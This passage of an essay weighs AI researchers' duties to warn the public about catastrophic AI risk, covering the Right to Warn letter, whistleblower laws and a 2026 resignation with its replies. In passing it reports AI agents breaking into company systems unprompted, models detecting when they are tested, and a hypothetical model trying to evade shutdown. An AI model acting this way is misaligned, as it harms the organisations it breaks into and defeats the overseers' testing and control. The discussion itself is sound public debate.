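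An ordinary researcher also has little reason to fear for her credibility, since calmly stating a view on policy did little harm in the experiments on public trust. Credibility may matter more to an organisation that depends on invitations. CeSIA had removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which Segerie called an error in his essay. When a reader urged him to put the page back, he said he would at some point but that it wasn't a priority, because the website was mostly there to open doors.

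### One duty or two?

Another commenter in the 2023 thread thought researchers should say clearly that AI could be catastrophic. He didn't think they should all call for a pause, or that a generic pause would be good policy. He thought climate scientists had helped by saying that warming was a real risk, and that pressing them to endorse particular remedies, such as an end to economic growth, had hurt the cause. He gave no evidence for this history, but the distinction between warning and advocacy doesn't depend on it. A researcher who has a view on the remedy can state it without campaigning for it.

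Candour and advocacy are therefore separate duties, if advocacy is a duty at all. Karnofsky said openly that he wanted a pause but didn't campaign for one, while someone who campaigns against deepfakes because she secretly fears extinction advocates without being candid. Whether a researcher should spend years on advocacy depends on her talents, what her research would otherwise achieve and how many other people are already advocating.

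Advocacy and candour are connected, though, because people who advocate have to be more careful to be candid. A researcher who never speaks to officials doesn't mislead them about her views. Once she recommends a bill on safety reports, they will wonder how much safer it would make them, and if she thinks it would barely help, she has to say so.

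## 2024 to 2026: Warnings from employees of AI companies

Employees of AI companies have risked more by speaking out than policy advisers who fear looking like cranks. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, Vox reported that month. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and staff who signed could not even mention that the agreement existed.

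Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024, even though refusing could mean losing his vested shares. He estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly once it got close to AGI. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it wouldn't take anyone's vested shares and released most former staff from their promise not to criticize the company.

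The agreement also did harm that Kokotajlo couldn't undo by refusing to sign. Outsiders can take some reassurance when people leave a company and none of them complains, but that silence is very weak evidence if they have all traded away their right to complain.

Staff who stayed had a different reason to keep quiet. The company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of the leading AI companies, for a report that the US State Department commissioned. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, said many of the employees who confided in him expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*.

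### The right to warn

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried to remove some of these obstacles. In an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
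2. They will give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, which suggests how much they needed the second principle. The fourth principle resembles De George's rule that an engineer should try every channel inside her company before going public. But the signatories added that employees should stay free to take their concerns to the public until an adequate anonymous channel exists. They also explained that existing law didn't help them much, because whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and a company can build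 a dangerous AI system without breaking any law.

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, addresses part of this complaint by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Companies that develop the most advanced AI may not punish these employees for reporting that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if their employer has done nothing illegal. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. These employees may also report breaches of the law's own rules. To be protected, they must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the right responsibilities. These clauses don't cover reports to newspapers, or employees who train the models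 rather than assess their risks.

European law gives more protection to people who speak publicly, but on a narrower range of subjects. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. They protect even a person who goes straight to the public, if she has good grounds to think the breach puts the public in imminent or manifest danger. But there has to be a breach, and racing to build a superintelligence may not be one.

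The American protection for whistleblowers may not last. Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. If Congress passed it, employees in California would have few state rules left whose violation they could report.

The letter claims a permission to warn and these laws grant one, but neither obliges an employee to use it. They still affect whether she has a duty to warn, because that depends partly on what she would lose by speaking. A researcher who would lose most of her family's savings has a good excuse for silence, but that excuse no longer applies if the company can't take the savings.

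### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Kokotajlo's departure was one of several. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". In *Doom and Gloom*, Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Her complaint was much more specific than Sharma's, though it concerned a much smaller danger.

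Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report that draws on his interview with the Wall Street Journal. He stayed four months and announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September.

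Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He said the people building them "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, these executives and researchers have been doing what Leahy and Gabe complained about in 2023.

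He then tried to explain why people who believe this keep building AI. He said that many at OpenAI haven't grasped what is at stake, while those at Anthropic have, but think nobody else will act responsibly and so they must build it first. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should be able to start from its own office chat. He argued that anyone should be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available before rushing the work of making AI safe.

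Most of this is warning and accusation, with some tentative advocacy near the end. Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down. But he didn't think the world was on track to avoid a global race, and said preventing one "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) describes this as a call to follow his lead, but a researcher can call for different conditions without resigning.

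The announcement had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios, and 169 million by 13 September, according to the software blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike got when he resigned from OpenAI. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it carefully will be much lower. Fortune (2026) pointed out that people in more senior positions had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023.

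### The replies

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct about what people at Anthropic believe. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that he put the risk of extinction above 10% and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Aligning an AI system means getting it to act as its developers intend.

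Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are generally more concerned, and that companies carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise win. He said researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no robust way to align them. To the extent that there is a plan, he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment work to align their successors. He also said that many staff desperately want to slow down, and that this was why he had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter.

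Like Coxon, Hubinger and Marks said that people at Anthropic fear extinction, but neither fully endorsed his accusation that the company was irresponsible. Hubinger thought it was doing its best in a bad situation.

Paul Christiano, whose silence Leahy and Gabe had once criticized as the most conspicuous, also wrote publicly that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die". He joined OpenAI's board and safety committee that same week, so he evidently didn't think that people with such fears must stay away from AI companies.

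The US Defense Department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warning. At a defence conference he said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", and described Coxon's message as a collection of existing fears in one well-written tweet, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. But Coxon had complained that competition drives companies to take the risk, so Michael needed to explain why the market would restrain them. He also wasn't a neutral judge of Anthropic, since the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with the company and was moving its classified work elsewhere. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected more directly, saying that he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic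 scenario in which AI kills everyone.

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, published in Fortune, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had left the public anxious and unsure what to do. She wrote that he proposed no new law, identified no project to shut down and published no emails or screenshots. She overlooked the temporary ban, which he mentioned only in passing, and he did give researchers at the companies something to do. But she was right that he gave ordinary readers no course of action. A friend of hers who covers arts and culture had asked her what to do.

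A warning doesn't have to include a remedy. But people who hear that there is solvent in their water can at least stop drinking from the tap, and nobody can take a similar precaution against superintelligence. Without becoming a lobbyist, Coxon could have added a sentence telling readers that the decision lies with legislators and that they could ask their own legislators what they intended to do.

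### De George's conditions

Forlini's demand for evidence is close to one of the five conditions De George set for engineers who go public about a dangerous product. Coxon's case is a good test of all five.

The harm has to be serious, and extinction is. De George wrote about products that *will* harm the public, whereas Coxon said that AI could. But a one in ten chance of killing everyone should be enough, so Coxon satisfies this condition if the estimate is even roughly right.

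He should also have told his superiors. He didn't say in his posts that he had, though Anthropic's managers already knew of the danger. According to paddo, Dario Amodei, who runs the company, wrote days after the resignation, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

De George next requires an engineer to exhaust the other channels, up to the board of directors. Coxon had little time for that in his four months at Anthropic, and he hasn't said publicly that he went to either board. On a strict reading, then, he wasn't yet permitted to speak. He could reply that the danger comes from the race, which no single board can end. But according to SMARTmania, the researcher Geoffrey Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. If Irving is right, Coxon could have asked Anthropic's board to stop,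 though a new employee could hardly have expected it to agree to give up the company's main project.

The evidence is harder to judge, because it differs among Coxon's claims. He said that people building AI fear it could kill everyone. He offered only his word for this, but two colleagues confirmed it almost immediately, and an impartial observer should now believe it. The evidence for his claim that neither company was acting responsibly is thin. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he worried about the future, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. Observers who already think it reckless to race towards superintelligence need no further proof of irresponsibility, but the posts describe no incident that would change anyone else's mind.

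The most important claim is that AI could kill everyone. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it would be reckless to ignore them because the speakers see models that the public doesn't. The best public evidence was the attack on Hugging Face, which showed that AI agents can break into a company without anyone asking them to, but not that they could take over the world. Coxon told Axios that models know when people are testing them, which would make reassuring test results less reliable. This is relevant, but an impartial observer would want to see the tests. Coxon therefore fails the fourth condition on the claim that AI could kill everyone.

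De George's last condition is a good reason to expect that going public will prevent the harm, and Coxon had almost none. Warnings from more famous people had not stopped anyone, and he could not have known that his would spread so far. In November he told reporters that he "was very surprised by everything". Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, compared the public mood to a powder keg that he had stumbled into. Still, a small chance can be enough when the danger is extinction, and Coxon's chance depended on a public mood that nobody had measured.

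De George's standards did not oblige Coxon to go public, and perhaps did not even permit it. But De George meant his conditions for people who expose their employer's affairs, and Coxon exposed very little. He reported his own fears, described the attitudes of unnamed colleagues and released no documents.

His discretion also left him with little evidence to show. Suppose he had published a confidential test in which an Anthropic model tried to evade shutdown. Outside experts could have checked his interpretation, and legislators would have had something specific to ask the company about. But he would have broken a promise of confidentiality and might have helped other people build the same thing. To justify that, he would have needed to satisfy most of De George's conditions. Employees who want to warn the public often have to choose between giving a warning that people can't check and making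 a disclosure that is hard to justify.

### What shares prove

Employees of AI companies have so much money at stake that disinterestedness, in Merton's sense, is a lot to ask of them. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and most of Coxon's former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

It's less clear whether employees' financial interests lead them to understate the danger or exaggerate it. People usually suspect those with shares of playing it down, as a tobacco scientist might. Critics of the AI companies suspect the opposite. They say that a company claiming its product could end the world is also claiming the product is enormously powerful, and that established firms would benefit from the regulations they ask for.

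The critics' account is possible, but the events of September don't fit it very well. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, responded to the posts by demanding that Anthropic's share sale stop until someone had investigated the claims. Few companies would want that result from advertising. A company that sells shares must also tell investors about serious risks, and it is awkward to explain to them that its own head of alignment science says there is no plan. The sale went ahead at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the nearly $2 trillion in earlier reports. The difference is no evidence that the warnings frightened investors, because valuations reported before a sale are rough and many other things could have lowered this one.

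Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that this meant he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

His leaving before his shares vested is good evidence that he was sincere. To illustrate with invented numbers, a reader might start out thinking he was equally likely to be afraid or pretending. If one in ten researchers who are truly afraid would leave that early, but only one in a hundred who are pretending would, the reader should then think it about 91% likely that he was sincere. The figure would be lower if pretenders could expect to gain fame or a better job by resigning.

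But none of this bears much on whether he was right, since people have given up much more than shares for beliefs that turned out to be false. Hubinger and Marks had already made clear that fear of extinction is common inside Anthropic, so one more sincere believer is little further evidence that the fear is justified. A good argument, even from a rich executive with a large stake, is better evidence of danger than a sacrifice by someone who offers no argument.

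Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he hadn't given them up. He answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that people mocked him for this, and that within days he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

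His first answer hurt his reputation, but it undermined his warning less than the mockery implied. His shares will probably be worth more if OpenAI grows quickly, and he was asking it to slow down, so he had a financial reason to say the opposite. But if the critics are right that fear is good advertising, a widely reported warning might have made him richer. His promise to donate removes that reason for doubt too, but introduces a smaller one, because he now has a stake in organisations that depend on people taking the danger seriously.

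Kokotajlo's sacrifice was different because he had to risk his shares to be able to speak at all. An employee whose company doesn't make keeping shares conditional on silence can speak freely and keep hers. Insisting that she give them up first would be a mistake, because people with children or debts would then stay silent, and the public would hear mainly from those who could afford the loss. If she discloses what she owns, listeners can take it into account. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind did something like this in one of Palisade Research's interviews, encouraging viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

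### Leaving or staying

Axios judged that Coxon's warning became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it. A person who has resigned may have a grudge, and his knowledge goes out of date once he leaves. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that Hubinger was responsible for the work he was describing. His written statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence was an admission against his employer's interest, on a matter he knows better than almost anyone. Anthropic could also have contradicted him if it had a plan. His statement is therefore better evidence than his 10% estimate, which is the kind of guess that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

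An employee who warns the public but stays at the company has to explain why he stays. The computer scientist Cal Newport titled his response to Hubinger *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger had made no threat, but someone might hear one when an employee says that his company's technology could kill everybody and then goes back to work. Marks answered that he does safety research because he hopes it will make the worst outcomes less likely. Neel Nanda told Palisade much the same. This is a good reason for a safety researcher to stay if the work helps, but Coxon couldn't have given that reason without changing teams, because his job was to make models more capable.

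He later told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure leaving was right, because he might have had more impact by "staying and doing safety research", and that he might go back. He also said the companies only pay lip service to slowing down, to keep worried employees from leaving en masse. If he is right, these employees have some power while they stay and lose it by resigning. Wiblin agrees that companies fear losing staff, and thinks this is part of why loud internal objections have achieved a lot for the modest effort people have put into them.

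Palisade's interviews are the largest set of such statements on camera. Palisade filmed 22 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and at first released 12 of the interviews. It says the sample isn't representative, because its staff approached people through their own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. The only one from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon, so it had a view when it chose whom to film and what to release.

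So nobody can use the series to estimate what share of employees are afraid. The AI Impacts survey is better for that, despite its low response rate. But the interviews do show that current employees of at least one leading company, Google DeepMind, could talk about extinction on camera under their own names. A colleague who says her job makes this impossible would have to explain how her position differs from Nanda's.

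Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say the company used a pretext to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Balesni, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says he never shared OpenAI's intellectual property.

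Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI hasn't published details of what it says the three disclosed. The three warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. An employee who doesn't know whether Balesni was fired for leaking secrets or for talking to METR will hesitate to talk to METR herself. The Right to Warn signatories had asked for a protected way to reach independent experts, but SB 53 doesn't list outside research groups among those an employee can safely report to.

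Employees who mainly have criticism to offer may do better to leave, which removes this danger. Those who can say something specific about unfinished work, as Hubinger did, are more useful if they stay, as long as they can say it without hiding much of what they think.

### The months after the resignation

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei called for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said his company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Members of Congress drew attention to bills such as the FRONTIER Act, which would set up oversight of advanced models, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause their development until there are safety rules. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", though he had previously argued against regulation because of competition with China.

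Much of this had begun before Coxon resigned. In July, over a thousand employees had called for tools to control the pace, and both companies had paused some work after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called for a coordinated slowdown and government action. The break-ins could have led to both Coxon's resignation and the executives' statements. His posts probably affected the timing, and they brought the subject to people who don't follow AI, but it's hard to say what else would have been different without them.

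The companies also kept developing AI. At the end of August, OpenAI started training a model much more powerful than its best public one. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share sale ever, and it was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market.

Coxon spent that day, 19 November, outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, where he spoke to protesters who wanted a ban on AI that builds its own successors. In September he had written that a temporary ban might be necessary. Now he said that Anthropic should refuse to let AI improve itself in this way, and accused it of planning to start as early as 2027. He told the news agency AFP, "It's a political problem now, not a technical problem," and said he would have liked to do safety research but didn't think there was enough time.
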